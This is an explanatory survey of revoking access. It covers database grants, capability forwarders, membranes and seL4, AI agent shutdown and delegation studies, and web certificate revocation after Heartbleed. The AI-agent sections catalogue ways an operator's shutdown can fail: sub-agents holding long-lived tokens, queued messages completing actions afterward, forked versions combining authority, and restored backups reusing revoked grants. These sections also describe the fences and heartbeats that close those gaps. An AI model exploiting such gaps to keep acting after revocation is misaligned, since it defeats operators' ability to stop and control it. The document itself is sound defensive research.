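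The effect of a revocation can also depend on timing. In an example from Cramer and Casini, A has granted a right to both B and C. B is about to make a redundant grant of the same right to C, while A is about to delete B's right with a strong, global revocation. C is unaffected if A acts first, but if B does, C loses access altogether, including the right that came directly from A. When programs act within milliseconds, the order could be a matter of chance.

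Cramer and Casini also considered what happens when the revoker proves unreliable. Suppose A grants a right to B and gives C the power to override other people's grants. C deletes B's right. A then discovers that C is unreliable and removes C's power, but B still has no access until somebody grants it again. If C had revoked the right by issuing a negative authorisation, the system could have made that authorisation lapse when C lost the power to issue it. They therefore recommend using negative authorisations for every revocation that overrides other people's grants, even one that a later grant may undo. This makes the revocation reversible, which is useful when the evidence behind it may be wrong.

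### Capability tokens and forwarders

All the systems described so far keep a central record of who may do what. A capability token instead lets its holder use the resource without appearing on any list. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, identified a conflict between letting people pass such tokens on freely and letting the grantor take access back later. He wanted both because trust changes over time, as when an employee leaves a company or a tenant is late with the rent.

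Once Bob has a capability token for a resource, nobody else can remove the token, not even the resource's creator, and the token alone is enough to use the resource. These two facts led many computer scientists to believe that capability tokens ruled out revocation. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) quotes one paper that calls revocation "infeasible".

Alice can keep Bob's access revocable by using a method credited to Redell. She creates a forwarder, a small program that passes every request on to the resource, and gives Bob a token for the forwarder instead of the resource itself. She keeps a separate control that can switch the forwarder off. While the forwarder is on, Bob can use it as if it were the resource. When Alice switches it off, Bob still has his token but can no longer use it to reach the resource.

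This also works for anyone Bob has passed his token to. If he gave a copy to Ted, Ted's requests go through the same forwarder and stop at the same moment. Alice does not need to know that Ted exists, a considerable advantage over a system that has to find and delete each grant.

Forwarders give the same result as System R in the earlier example without using timestamps. A gives B and C separate forwarders. At time 25, D has only the token that came through B, so that is the one it passes to E. When A cuts B's forwarder, E loses access, but D can still use the token from C. The two methods differ if D grants E access at time 35 instead. System R would let E keep access, because D had a right from C by then. With forwarders, E keeps access only if D passed on the token from C.

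The grantor has to arrange this in advance. If Alice gives Bob a direct token for the resource, she cannot revoke that token by adding a forwarder later. She also needs a separate forwarder for each recipient she may want to cut off individually. SDM, a 1998 delegation protocol described in *Revocation*, lets users switch off revocability if performance is a problem or if they know they will never need it. Switching it off is risky for an AI system because its dangers may emerge only after release.

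Miller and colleagues attribute the mistaken belief that capabilities cannot be revoked partly to a misleading analogy. People often compare a capability token to a key that its holder can copy and hand to anybody. A key opens a fixed lock, with no way to put a forwarder in between, so access under that model really is irrevocable. Their solution of using a forwarder applies to systems in which a token can lead to another program as easily as to a file. They thought SPKI, a scheme that uses signed certificates as keys, could in principle support a similar arrangement, but they had not heard of anyone using one.

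In a mailing-list post named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, Gutmann (2015) objected that anyone can demolish a "myth" by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that need not work in practice. This is a weak criticism of forwarders, because a system called CAP-III implemented Redell's method, and two later operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, reduced its overhead by remembering where each chain of forwarders led. Gutmann's point about adoption is stronger, since none of these became a mainstream operating system. But forwarders do not require a special operating system. Alan Karp describes them as an option for any capability system in the online discussion *Comparing capability systems* (2026).

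### Membranes and derivation trees

Access gained through a simple forwarder can survive after the forwarder is revoked. Suppose Alice gives Bob's program a forwarder to a folder, and the program uses it to request one of the folder's files. The folder returns a token for that file. If the forwarder passes the token on unchanged, the program has direct access to the file, which will continue after Alice cuts off access to the folder.

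A membrane closes this gap by wrapping every token that passes through it. When the folder returns a file token, the membrane gives Bob a new forwarder to the file instead. If Bob uses the file to reach another object, the membrane wraps that object's token too. One switch controls all these forwarders, so Alice can cut off Bob's access to everything he reached through the folder in one action.

The membrane also wraps tokens that Bob passes to the folder. For example, Bob might give the folder a token for one of his programs so that the folder can notify him of changes. If that token weren't wrapped, the folder could still use it after revocation to send Bob a new token. Because it is wrapped, revocation disables it too. A membrane doesn't affect tokens that Bob obtained elsewhere, so Alice must make sure he has no other way to reach the same files.

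The seL4 kernel, the small core of an operating system, can instead delete the tokens themselves. It can do this because it keeps all tokens in slots that it manages, gives programs only references to those slots, and records which tokens came from which others in a derivation tree. When a program revokes a token, the kernel follows the tree and deletes every token below it, wherever the holders keep them. The revoked token itself remains, so its holder can grant access again.

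The tree does not record every step in a chain. An ordinary original token can have only one level of copies below it. If B receives a copy from A and passes a copy of it to D, the kernel records D's token beside B's rather than beneath it. A can delete both tokens, but B cannot use the same operation to revoke only D's.

seL4 allows an extra level in the chain of grants for tokens that let programs send messages. Program A can make one marked token for B and another for C, keep both, and give B and C copies. If A then revokes the token marked for B, seL4 deletes B's copy and any copies B passed on, without affecting C's chain.

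CHERI, a design that builds capability tokens into a computer's processor, can avoid the need for later revocation in some cases. *Efficient and Provable Local Capability Revocation* describes its "local" tokens, which a program can use but can store only on the stack, an area of memory for temporary working data. An untrusted component therefore loses access when it finishes its task, provided the system ensures that it cannot find an old token on the stack when it runs again.

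These methods all require the kernel, the processor or a forwarder to stand between the holder and the resource. seL4 cannot delete a password that somebody has written down, or a token that a program has sent to another computer as a string of characters. The grantor has to rely on the server that receives the password or token to refuse it.

### Delays before revocation takes effect

A revocation is fully effective only if the system checks the holder's right at every use. Griffiths and Wade observed that this takes a lot of computation, because people use tables constantly, and that revocations are rare. System R therefore checks a user's right to a table once per transaction, a group of commands that the database treats as a unit, and stores the result until the transaction ends. If E starts a long transaction at time 39 and has already passed the check when A revokes B's right at time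 40, E can keep reading the table until the transaction ends.

Such a leftover action is an in-flight effect, which the system authorised before the revocation but which still happens afterwards. A similar difficulty arises in Flask, a security architecture for operating systems. Its security server decides who may do what, but the components that control files and other objects keep local copies of those decisions. *Revocation Support Mechanisms* calls this the most difficult complication in the design, because the server and the components must coordinate whenever the policy changes. Forwarders raise the same issue if a system stores where they lead, since it must delete that record when the grantor cuts the forwarder. On the web, a cancelled website certificate can likewise stay in use because of stored answers about its validity.

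The acceptable delay depends on how much harm a holder can do in the meantime. If transactions last a second, waiting for them to end is usually harmless. But if an AI agent has permission to run for a day and the grantor checks that permission only at the start, the grant is effectively irrevocable for that day.

### Copies beyond the checkpoint

Griffiths and Wade's rule makes the authorisation records look as if the grant had never happened, but it doesn't undo anything the user did with the grant. In the example, E could read the table from time 25 to time 40. If E saved its contents in a private file, A's revocation does not affect that file. Griffiths and Wade knew this, and excluded authorised users who copy data for others from the problem they addressed.

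In this system, revoking access to a table also ends access through views of it, but not access to copies. A view is a stored query that computes its answer from the underlying table each time somebody uses it. Suppose D defines a view of A's table and gives E access to it. If D later loses its right to the table, the database deletes the view, and E loses access too. But if D copies the same rows into a new table, D holds every right over that table as its creator. A's revocation doesn't affect the new table, even though it may contain the same information as the view.

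Neither forwarders nor membranes can take back information that has already passed through them. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes tokens, which give access, from data such as numbers, which give only information. A membrane can wrap a token for a file, but it has to pass the file's text through unchanged, or Bob could not read it. Once he has the text, he does not need to send another request that the membrane could block.

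Someone who has lost every right can also keep receiving information. Miller and Shapiro describe Alice, who may read a file, and Bob, who may not. As long as Alice sends him copies of the text, Bob can in effect read the file through her. A negative authorisation against Bob does not prevent this, because he never asks the system for access. The grantor would have to discover what Alice is doing and either revoke her right or block her communication with Bob.

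Blocking communication can sometimes make even copies recoverable. Miller and colleagues explain that a capability system can confine a program by giving it no token that leads outside its own compartment. A grantor could let such a program read a secret file, then destroy the compartment and every copy in it. This exception is narrow because the program is useful only if some output leaves the compartment, and that output may contain part of the secret. Miller and Shapiro also leave aside covert and side channels, through which a program can leak information indirectly, such as by how long it takes to respond.

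A forwarder that passes queries to an AI model can cut off the customer, the contractor and the contractor's agent together. If the forwarder instead controls access to the file of weights, it is useful only until somebody has read the whole file, because that person can keep a copy.

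## Tests of revocation in systems of AI agents

A forwarder can block an AI agent's next request, but the agent may already have started other work. Agents hand subtasks to other agents, pass on credentials, leave jobs in queues and schedule actions for later. Much of this work can continue after the agent's session ends.

In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software. The assistant begins writing insecure patches, so the operator shuts it down. But each sub-agent holds an access token that lasts an hour, so it can keep changing and deploying code until the token expires.

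Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's plan is usually incomplete when somebody grants it authority, because the agent finds out which files and tools it needs as it works. The grantor therefore can't list in advance everything the agent may later have to be stopped from doing. The agent may also retry an operation without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded.

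Operators also have more reasons to revoke an agent's access than an employee's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a changed prompt or model, a poisoned memory, a leaked credential and a cancelled workflow among the triggers. It recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that operators don't confuse revoking an agent with deleting its records.

### What cancellation and token revocation guarantee

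To stop an agent, an operator typically cancels its task, revokes its token and ends its process. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sets out what each of these steps establishes.

Two common standards for agents, MCP (which connects them to tools) and A2A (which connects them to each other), treat cancellation as a request. Under A2A, for example, the receiving service attempts to cancel but doesn't guarantee success. This is sensible, because a remote service may already be past the point where it can stop. OAuth, a standard that lets software act for a user without knowing the user's password, has a procedure for revoking a token that the operator names, but other credentials derived from that token may still work.

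| What the operator observes | What it establishes | What can still take effect |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | The service accepted or attempted it | Work under way, subtasks, prepared operations |
| The issuer confirms that it has revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived credentials, accepted jobs, approvals that other servers have stored |
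| The agent's process has ended | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, queued jobs, scheduled triggers |

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that actions in widely used agent frameworks can still take effect after the framework reports a cancellation or timeout.

### A queued message that completes a reservation

Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which all three of these observations are correct and the agent's work continues anyway. Two root authorities, A and B, both entitle the same remote worker to act. Root authorities are the original grants from which all later permissions derive. A and B might be the authorisations of two different customers.

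1. Work under A's authority places a message in a durable queue, which keeps its contents even if programs stop. It also makes a reservation with an outside provider.
2. The operator's control program cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement.
3. It revokes the token that started the task.
4. It sees that the local process has ended.
5. The remote worker picks up the message and completes the reservation.

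The message was already in the queue when the shutdown began, and steps 2 to 4 did not remove it. If the reservation was for a payment, the money leaves the account after the operator has every reason to think the agent has stopped.

Deleting the remote worker would prevent this, but it would also stop the work that B has authorised. If the operator leaves the worker in place, A's job could continue by using the permission that B gave the worker. The operator needs a way to stop whatever depends on A without disturbing what depends on B.

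### Retiring the root authority

In Zhu and Wang's remedy, a central ledger divides each root authority's life into numbered periods called epochs. To shut down A's work, the ledger retires A's current epoch and freezes a list of the services that the work can reach and the messages already in transit. Zhu and Wang call this step the cut. Afterwards, nobody can use the old epoch to issue or enlarge a permission, but agents can still use the permissions they already have.

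The system must therefore put a fence at every point where an agent's action can take effect, such as a payment gateway or a database. Each fence rejects any action that relies on the retired epoch. The fences must be outside the agent because the agent may not cooperate.

The system cannot install all the fences at the same instant, so some actions will arrive during installation. Each service uses its own record of events to decide these cases, so nobody needs to compare the clocks of different services. If the service accepted the action before its fence was in place, the action stands and the service issues a receipt for it. If the action came later, the service rejects it.

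B's work survives because the system records which authority each job is using. If a job is using A but either A or B could authorise it, the system can switch it to B in a single step, provided B's authority is current and the job's remaining operation stays the same. A job that needs both cannot continue without A.

The next step is to account for messages in transit, because two services can each correctly report that they have no work pending while a message is travelling between them. The system gives every message a unique identifier and matches each record of sending to exactly one of three outcomes: the recipient accepted the message into a job that the system is tracking, a fence rejected it, or it expired. Comparing the number of messages sent with the number received would be unsafe, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

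Finally, the system reports one of three results:

- **Quiescent:** every fence is in place, every earlier acceptance has a receipt, and the system has accounted for every message and job.
- **Not quiescent:** the system knows of something that could still take effect or that it has not accounted for.
- **Indeterminate:** the evidence is missing or contradictory.

Waiting never changes either of the last two into "quiescent". "Quiescent" means only that A's retired authority can produce no new effects at the listed services, so the worker may still be running B's jobs.

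### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all 17 had the outcome they had specified in advance. The most informative cases compared three ways of stopping the same late action. In each, a separate worker process first confirmed that it had scheduled the action. The test program then sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before attempting the action.

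| What the test program did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and the cut, without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, the cut and a fence | 0 of 2 |

The worker had scheduled the action before the three procedures diverged, so the difference in outcome comes from the fence. The fence also rejected the late action in a case where the system restarted and in another where a second process had loaded its data before the cut. In other cases, a message was still in transit or a fence was missing, so the system correctly did not report "quiescent".

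A suite this small can show that a failure is possible and that one implementation handles it as designed, but not how often the failure happens. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the expected results and the system under test, so 17 out of 17 is closer to a developer's tests of their own software than to an estimate of reliability. They also wrote a separate program to check the records, which agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records they had deliberately falsified. This makes a simple programming error less likely, but the program would not expose a danger they had not thought of.

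The tests also used no outside services. The "effects" were entries in a local file, and labels such as "MCP" described the kind of service each case imitated. The broader claim, that the system never wrongly reports "quiescent", comes from a mathematical proof, which assumes, among other things, that the list of services is complete and that every fence works.

### Revocations that servers store but do not enforce

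*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger test on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak, an identity server, sent revocations to two receivers, and each receiver passed them on to four gateways. The gateways decided whether an agent's tool calls could go ahead. After each revocation, the test made 225 tool calls, each of which would create a file or a database entry if allowed.

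When everything worked, the gateways denied all 225 calls. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged each revocation and stored it safely, so the identity server recorded a successful delivery. But the revocation never reached the four gateways. They allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in all 30 rounds on a second set of machines. Once the researchers removed the block, the gateways denied every call.

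The failure rate of about 50% follows from the design, because the faulty receiver served half the gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often such a fault occurs in practice. The test shows that an operator can receive a correct confirmation of delivery while half the system fails to apply the revocation.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a live GPT-4.1-mini agent that chose its own actions, and revoked its access after its first tool call. When the gateway enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and none succeeded. When the receivers had stored the revocation but the gateway was not enforcing it, the agent made 344 more calls across 20 runs and caused 145 changes to files and databases. The agent completed only 4 of its 60 tasks in the whole experiment, so these counts are weak evidence of how much a more competent agent would do.

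Liu, Yu and Zhang would call a revocation complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed it and a separate record shows no effects during a set period. They applied this standard to eight scenarios, and only one met it. Their monitor classified all eight correctly. A rule that treated a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it was wrong seven times, and a rule that relied on the gateways' confirmations was wrong five times. They had designed the monitor with these scenarios in mind, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than the failures of the simpler rules.

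Sending revocations by a second route reduces late calls but requires more messages. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways and 20% of deliveries suppressed, a system with a repair route allowed 0.9 late calls per gateway, against 50.5 for one in which gateways periodically checked a log. With 50% suppressed, the repair route allowed only 1.7 late calls per gateway. But it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, against 6 for the log, and exceeded the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance.

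### Revoking one grant and keeping the others

Other designs handle parts of the problem more simply. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) addresses who should lose access when a grantor withdraws a single grant. Its rule works like database revocation that ignores timestamps, so an agent keeps its access as long as any path of grants still leads to it from a root.

They compared VERA's rule with revoking the recipient of the withdrawn grant and everything below it. Their data came from 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, each run 20 times. Revoking everything below the recipient would have wrongly revoked shared agents, those with more than one grantor, in 320 cases. VERA kept all of them. The repeated runs make the sample look larger than it is, but 13 of the 25 combinations contained a shared agent, so the problem is not contrived.

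Revocation can also leave access in place that it should have ended, when a chain of delegation crosses from one company to another. Suppose A delegates to C, and C delegates to D at a different company. If A then withdraws its grant, a revocation that covers only A's company ends C's access but not D's.

VERA also warns against processing simultaneous revocations one at a time. Suppose A and B both withdraw their grants to C. A program that considers each withdrawal separately finds that C still has the other grant, so it leaves C's access in place even though C has no grant left. The program has to remove both grants first and then look for surviving paths.

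VERA determines who should lose access but relies on other systems to deliver that decision. Its rule also assumes that any one grant is enough for access. An agent that needs approval from both A and B should stop when either withdraws it, which requires a different rule.

### Ending a whole branch

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each delegated agent a capability token that records its holder, purpose, permitted operations and destinations, and the token it was derived from. An agent can pass on a narrower token but never a broader one. Revoking a token also revokes every token derived from it. A monitor outside the AI model checks the whole chain of tokens before each action, so a worker that wakes from a queue after its task has been cancelled can't use its old token.

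The main benchmark has 45 attacked cases, built from five office workflows, three ways of inserting malicious instructions and three types of violation, one of which is acting after revocation. One AI model proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and another in 44, and the monitor blocked it every time. The monitor also succeeded in all 10 cases that tested revocation or restrictions on data within a permitted tool, and outperformed fixed lists of allowed actions.

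If A and B give C separate tokens, the monitor can end A's branch and leave B's token valid, which avoids the side effects that VERA criticises. Revocation is still difficult if A and B share a single grant to C, or if C can finish A's job with B's token. DelegateGuard limits the second risk by tying each token to a purpose, but its protection depends on how well the original grant defines those purposes.

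The monitor also cannot stop every leak. In 90 longer conversations, it reduced the data leakage rate from 84% to 20%. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks through a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can see.

### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

With both VERA and DelegateGuard, somebody has to record a revocation, and that information has to reach the checkpoint. Deochake's system, HBHC, works without a revocation message. A parent agent regularly issues a signed "heartbeat", and its sub-agents must include a recent one whenever they prove their identity. If the operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents' credentials soon become useless. A service needs only the parent's public key and a clock to check the credentials, so revocation works even when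 the network is down.

This differs from ordinary status monitoring. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a signal, because a failed agent may be unable to report its own failure. The mark alerts observers but does not by itself invalidate the agent's credentials.

With a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, HBHC should end access within 40 seconds if the clocks agree. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. In a test with five workers, the operator shut down the agent in charge. Workers with one-hour OAuth tokens made another 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds measured, and their tokens still had nearly an hour left. Workers under HBHC, with a shorter limit of 20 seconds, made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

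Deochake also tested a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents. After the operator shut down the top agent, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds, again inside a 20-second limit. In a smaller stress test, an agent two levels down kept access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit.

The comparison with one-hour tokens overstates HBHC's advantage, because an operator could issue shorter tokens. HBHC's stronger advantage is that it needs no contact with a central server. Without one, however, a service cannot tell whether a parent has been shut down or its heartbeats are getting lost. In simulations with 10% of heartbeats lost, services denied 0.15% of legitimate requests. Accepting heartbeats for only 10 seconds would end access sooner but raise that rate to 1.11%.

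HBHC also relies on the parent's signing key staying secret. A thief who copies the key can keep producing valid heartbeats after the operator has shut the parent down. The operator then has to tell every service to stop trusting the key, which again depends on a network. Deochake proposes keeping the key in protected hardware.

None of the three designs fully resolves the queued reservation. VERA would correctly find that the shared worker still has B's authority, but it doesn't track the message. DelegateGuard could block the worker if completing the reservation required A's token and passed through its monitor. HBHC could block it if the worker had to authenticate again after A's last heartbeat expired. Neither check would apply if the provider had already accepted an instruction to complete the reservation by itself.

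A less drastic response is to restrict an agent while leaving its credentials valid. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) considers a chain in which A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and an attacker takes over A. C's credentials are still valid, but its instructions may now come from the attacker. The design limits what C may do under that chain of delegation without affecting its unrelated work. It can also restrict A's side of a task if C reads something malicious. The paper gives worked examples but no experiments, and the design depends on another system to detect the attack.

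### Agents that fork, are replaced or are rolled back

The agents discussed so far are fixed programs. Others can edit their own code, run several modified versions of themselves, or return to an earlier version, which makes it unclear which version holds the original grant. Zhu and Wang examine this problem in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026).

Suppose an agent is allowed to spend 100 units and run one copy at a time. It produces two modified versions, and each passes a safety check. If both inherit the original grant, they can run at the same time and spend 200 units between them. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they have twice the authority originally granted.

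Zhu and Wang identify five other ways in which checking each version separately can fail:

- Two versions combine partial permissions into an action that nobody authorised.
- A version that was offline during a revocation comes back and uses an old permission.
- A crash during replacement leaves both the old and new versions active.
- A restored version reuses a revoked grant or a budget that it has already spent.
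- A new version gets approval from certifiers under its own control.

The solution gives every version a new identity, even if its code is identical to an earlier version's. When an agent forks, its children divide its remaining authority. If it has used 30 of its 100 units, for example, two children might receive 40 and 30. The system disables the parent and activates the children in one step, so a crash cannot leave all three running. Replacing an agent works the same way, with a single successor.

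Revoking an agent's authority also revokes its descendants' authority. A descendant that was offline loses access when it next tries to act, because the system checks its ancestry each time. The descendant can continue only if it receives a new grant that does not derive from the revoked one.

Rolling back an agent restores its old code but not its old authority. If an operator revokes an agent's grant and later reinstalls the same version from a backup, the restored agent counts as new and must be authorised again before it can act. Otherwise anyone with a backup could undo a revocation.

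In tests on two simulated ways of running agents, the system made all 32 decisions as expected. It made the same decisions when Zhu and Wang connected it to one modified version from each of two public self-modifying systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is a little more realistic than their 17-case test, but they again chose the decisions and the correct answers. The prototype also does not verify who is sending a request, which a real deployment would have to do.

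### Services without evidence and effects already committed

Every method described here fails if an agent can reach a service that bypasses the checks. A service that accepts the checks is also a problem if it offers no way to list or fence its pending jobs. An outside observer can't tell whether such a service has nothing pending or holds a delayed job that will make a payment tomorrow. Zhu and Wang prove that no observer can always certify the first case without sometimes wrongly certifying the second, so their system reports "indeterminate".

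That result may be common in practice. The status information that MCP, A2A and OAuth provide covers only part of what Zhu and Wang's system needs, and a service would have to supply the rest. Before granting an agent access that they expect to revoke, an operator therefore has to consider which services the agent may use. A lost connection can also delay a "quiescent" report indefinitely, even if the agent has stopped.

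If a payment gateway accepted a transfer before its fence was in place, the system can report "quiescent" while the money is still in transit. Recovering the money is a separate task that needs its own authorisation, and it may be impossible. The receipts from each fence at least show the operator which late actions may need repair.

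## Measurements of revocation on the web and in disc players

The tests on agents were short and ran on machines the researchers controlled. The web offers a much larger record, because almost every secure website uses a credential that its issuer can revoke, and anyone can scan the internet to see what happens when one should be revoked.

### Certificates, revocation lists and status checks

A web certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority such as Let's Encrypt, that a public key belongs to a particular site. Browsers come with a list of the authorities they accept. The site proves its identity with the matching private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone who steals that key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless the authority revokes the certificate first.

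The server itself presents the certificate to each visitor, so an authority cannot cancel it by deleting its own copy. Browsers have to find out that the certificate has been revoked. One method is a revocation list, a signed file of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, reproduces a Let's Encrypt list dated 22 April 2026 with 1,562 entries. The next list was due on 1 May, so a browser that had saved this one could miss a new revocation for up to nine days. Lists can also be very large. The largest of the 2,800 that Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) collected for *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* was 76 MB.

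The other method is an online status check, known as OCSP. The browser sends the authority the serial number of one certificate and gets back a signed answer. This requires a much smaller download, but it delays the page and shows the authority which sites a person visits. The answer may also be out of date, since browsers can reuse it for several days.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

A browser checking whether a certificate has been revoked sometimes gets no answer, because the authority's server is down or somebody has blocked the query. The browser fails open if it then accepts the certificate and fails closed if it refuses it.

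Failing open largely defeats the purpose of checking. To impersonate a site, an attacker usually needs to control part of the victim's connection, for example by running the wireless network in a café. That attacker can normally also block the status query, and the browser will then accept the stolen certificate. The check still works against attackers who cannot block the query, but they are less common.

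Failing closed would stop the attacker, but an outage at one authority would make every site it certifies unreachable. Attackers could also take those sites down by flooding the authority's status server with traffic. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) reports that one company, Akamai, served 62% of all revocation responses.

Liu and colleagues favoured failing closed anyway, because it would warn users and push customers to complain to unreliable authorities. They also recognised that browser makers resisted because users blame a browser that refuses a page its rivals load.

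A site can avoid the extra query by fetching the authority's signed answer and sending it with the certificate, a practice called stapling. A thief running a fake site can leave the answer out, unless the certificate contains an instruction for browsers to reject it when the answer is missing. Few sites used even ordinary stapling. In March 2015, about 3% of certificates were served only by servers that supported it.

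### What site owners did after Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. It let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, possibly including the private key, without leaving a trace in the software's logs. Operators of vulnerable servers had to repair the software, obtain a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate.

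In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used Heartbleed as a natural experiment. They took 28 scans of the internet, roughly one a week from October 2013 to April 2014, and kept the valid certificates of the million most popular sites. They then tested which servers had run the flawed software. This gave them 107,712 certificates that had not expired by 30 April and whose keys could have leaked.

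Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had replaced only 26.7% of these certificates, and over 87% remained unrevoked. In 60% of the replacements that the researchers attributed to Heartbleed, the old certificate stayed valid, so anyone who had stolen its key could have kept using it. Another 4.1% of the replacements reused the old key, so they gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

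People caused most of the delay. Authorities had signed 95% of the revocation lists within the previous 24 hours, so they could add entries often. The number of revocations also dropped every weekend.

These figures are for exposed keys, and nobody knows how many of them attackers stole. The three-week period is also short, although by its end the number of sites revoking certificates each day had fallen close to its usual level. Liu and colleagues report that about 13% of affected owners had revoked their certificates after a month.

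Revocation also cost money. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites an estimate by the internet company Cloudflare that Heartbleed revocations added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bandwidth bill. Another authority, StartCom, issued certificates for free but charged $24.90 to revoke one.

A certificate authority may leave certificates in place even when it knows which ones to revoke. In 2020 Let's Encrypt announced that it would have to revoke over 3 million certificates because of a bug in its checks. It revoked 1.7 million and left the rest because revoking them on time would have broken too many sites.

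### Whether browsers checked

Liu and colleagues also tested how browsers check whether a certificate has been revoked. They created their own certificate authority, installed it in 30 combinations of browser and operating system, and built 244 test cases. These included cases where a certificate was on a revocation list and cases where the server that should have supplied the status did not respond.

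No browser in its default settings checked every certificate for revocation and rejected those whose status it could not obtain, though Internet Explorer came closest. None of the mobile browsers checked at all. The Android browsers requested stapled answers but ignored them, even when they were marked "revoked".

Chrome relied mainly on a short list of revocations that Google selected and sent to the browser. Only 0.35% of the 11.5 million revoked certificates in the study ever appeared on that list. For the 1,000 most popular sites, the list included 41 of 392 revoked certificates.

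Site owners and browser makers each had little reason to improve first. Owners argued that revoking certificates was pointless because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers cited how rarely owners revoked as a reason not to check.

### Complete lists inside the browser

The browser results are now out of date, at least for Firefox. In 2017, *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues) proposed compressing all revocations into a file small enough to send to every browser. The browser could then check certificates locally, so an attacker could not prevent the check by blocking the connection during a visit.

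Firefox's version depends on public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. A compact filter recognises every revoked certificate but also flags some valid ones by mistake. Since the logs show which certificates exist, Firefox's maker, Mozilla, can find these mistakes in advance and add a second filter to correct them. Schanck fitted the status of over 900 million valid and 8 million revoked certificates into 6.7 MB.

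According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the system has been on by default in desktop Firefox since version 137. It updates every 12 hours and downloads an average of 300 kB a day, whereas the ordinary revocation lists total 300 MB. Mozilla has since started bringing it to Android, where no browser checked for revoked certificates in 2015.

In tests, the filters covered 93% of the certificates that users encountered. Schanck believes that most of the others were too new to be included. This gap matters because owners are most likely to revoke a certificate soon after it is issued. The file also grows most in an emergency. Schanck estimates that an authority with 180 million certificates normally adds 0.29 MB, but would add 25.4 MB if it suddenly revoked half of them. He considers that unlikely, but a single week of faulty certificates could still add 10.6 MB.

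Chrome still uses a selected list, but since 2024 the list has included certificates that their authorities revoked with the reason "key compromise". Chrome should block these within 24 to 48 hours. On one day in October 2024, Schanck counted 28,575 such certificates across the web, and Chrome's list had 28,669 entries in total.

This would be sensible if the reasons were reliable, but Mozilla objects that about half of all revocations give no reason and that many of the others are ambiguous. Data from Heartbleed support the objection. Only about 1.2% of the revocations that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed were labelled "key compromise", although possible key theft was the reason for all of them.

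Meanwhile, the online status check is disappearing. Let's Encrypt turned its service off on 6 August 2025. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown and running costs as another. Google's certificate authority postponed the same step to 1 May 2026 because some users still depended on the checks (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

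### Expiry as a substitute for revocation

A certificate also expires automatically on a set date. The browser needs only a clock to enforce this, and the owner does not have to notice or report a theft. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime in stages. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls relying solely on revocation untenable, partly because several parties have to act before it works. Twenty-five authorities voted for the change and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it.

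The benefit is easy to estimate. If a thief steals a key at a uniformly random time in a certificate's life of *L* days, and nobody checks revocation, the thief can use the key for *L*/2 days on average, because a theft on day *t* leaves *L* − *t* days. The dates below come from Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*.

| Issued on or after | Maximum lifetime | Average exposure | Certificates needed per year |
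|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 0.9 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 1.8 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 3.7 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 7.8 |

Revocation could achieve the same reduction only if owners used it far more than they did in 2014. If certificates still lasted 398 days, every browser checked for revocation perfectly, and a fraction *x* of owners revoked immediately after a theft, the average exposure would be 199(1 − *x*) days. Reducing that to 23.5 days would require *x* to be about 0.88, but the fraction of owners who had revoked a month after Heartbleed was only about 0.13.

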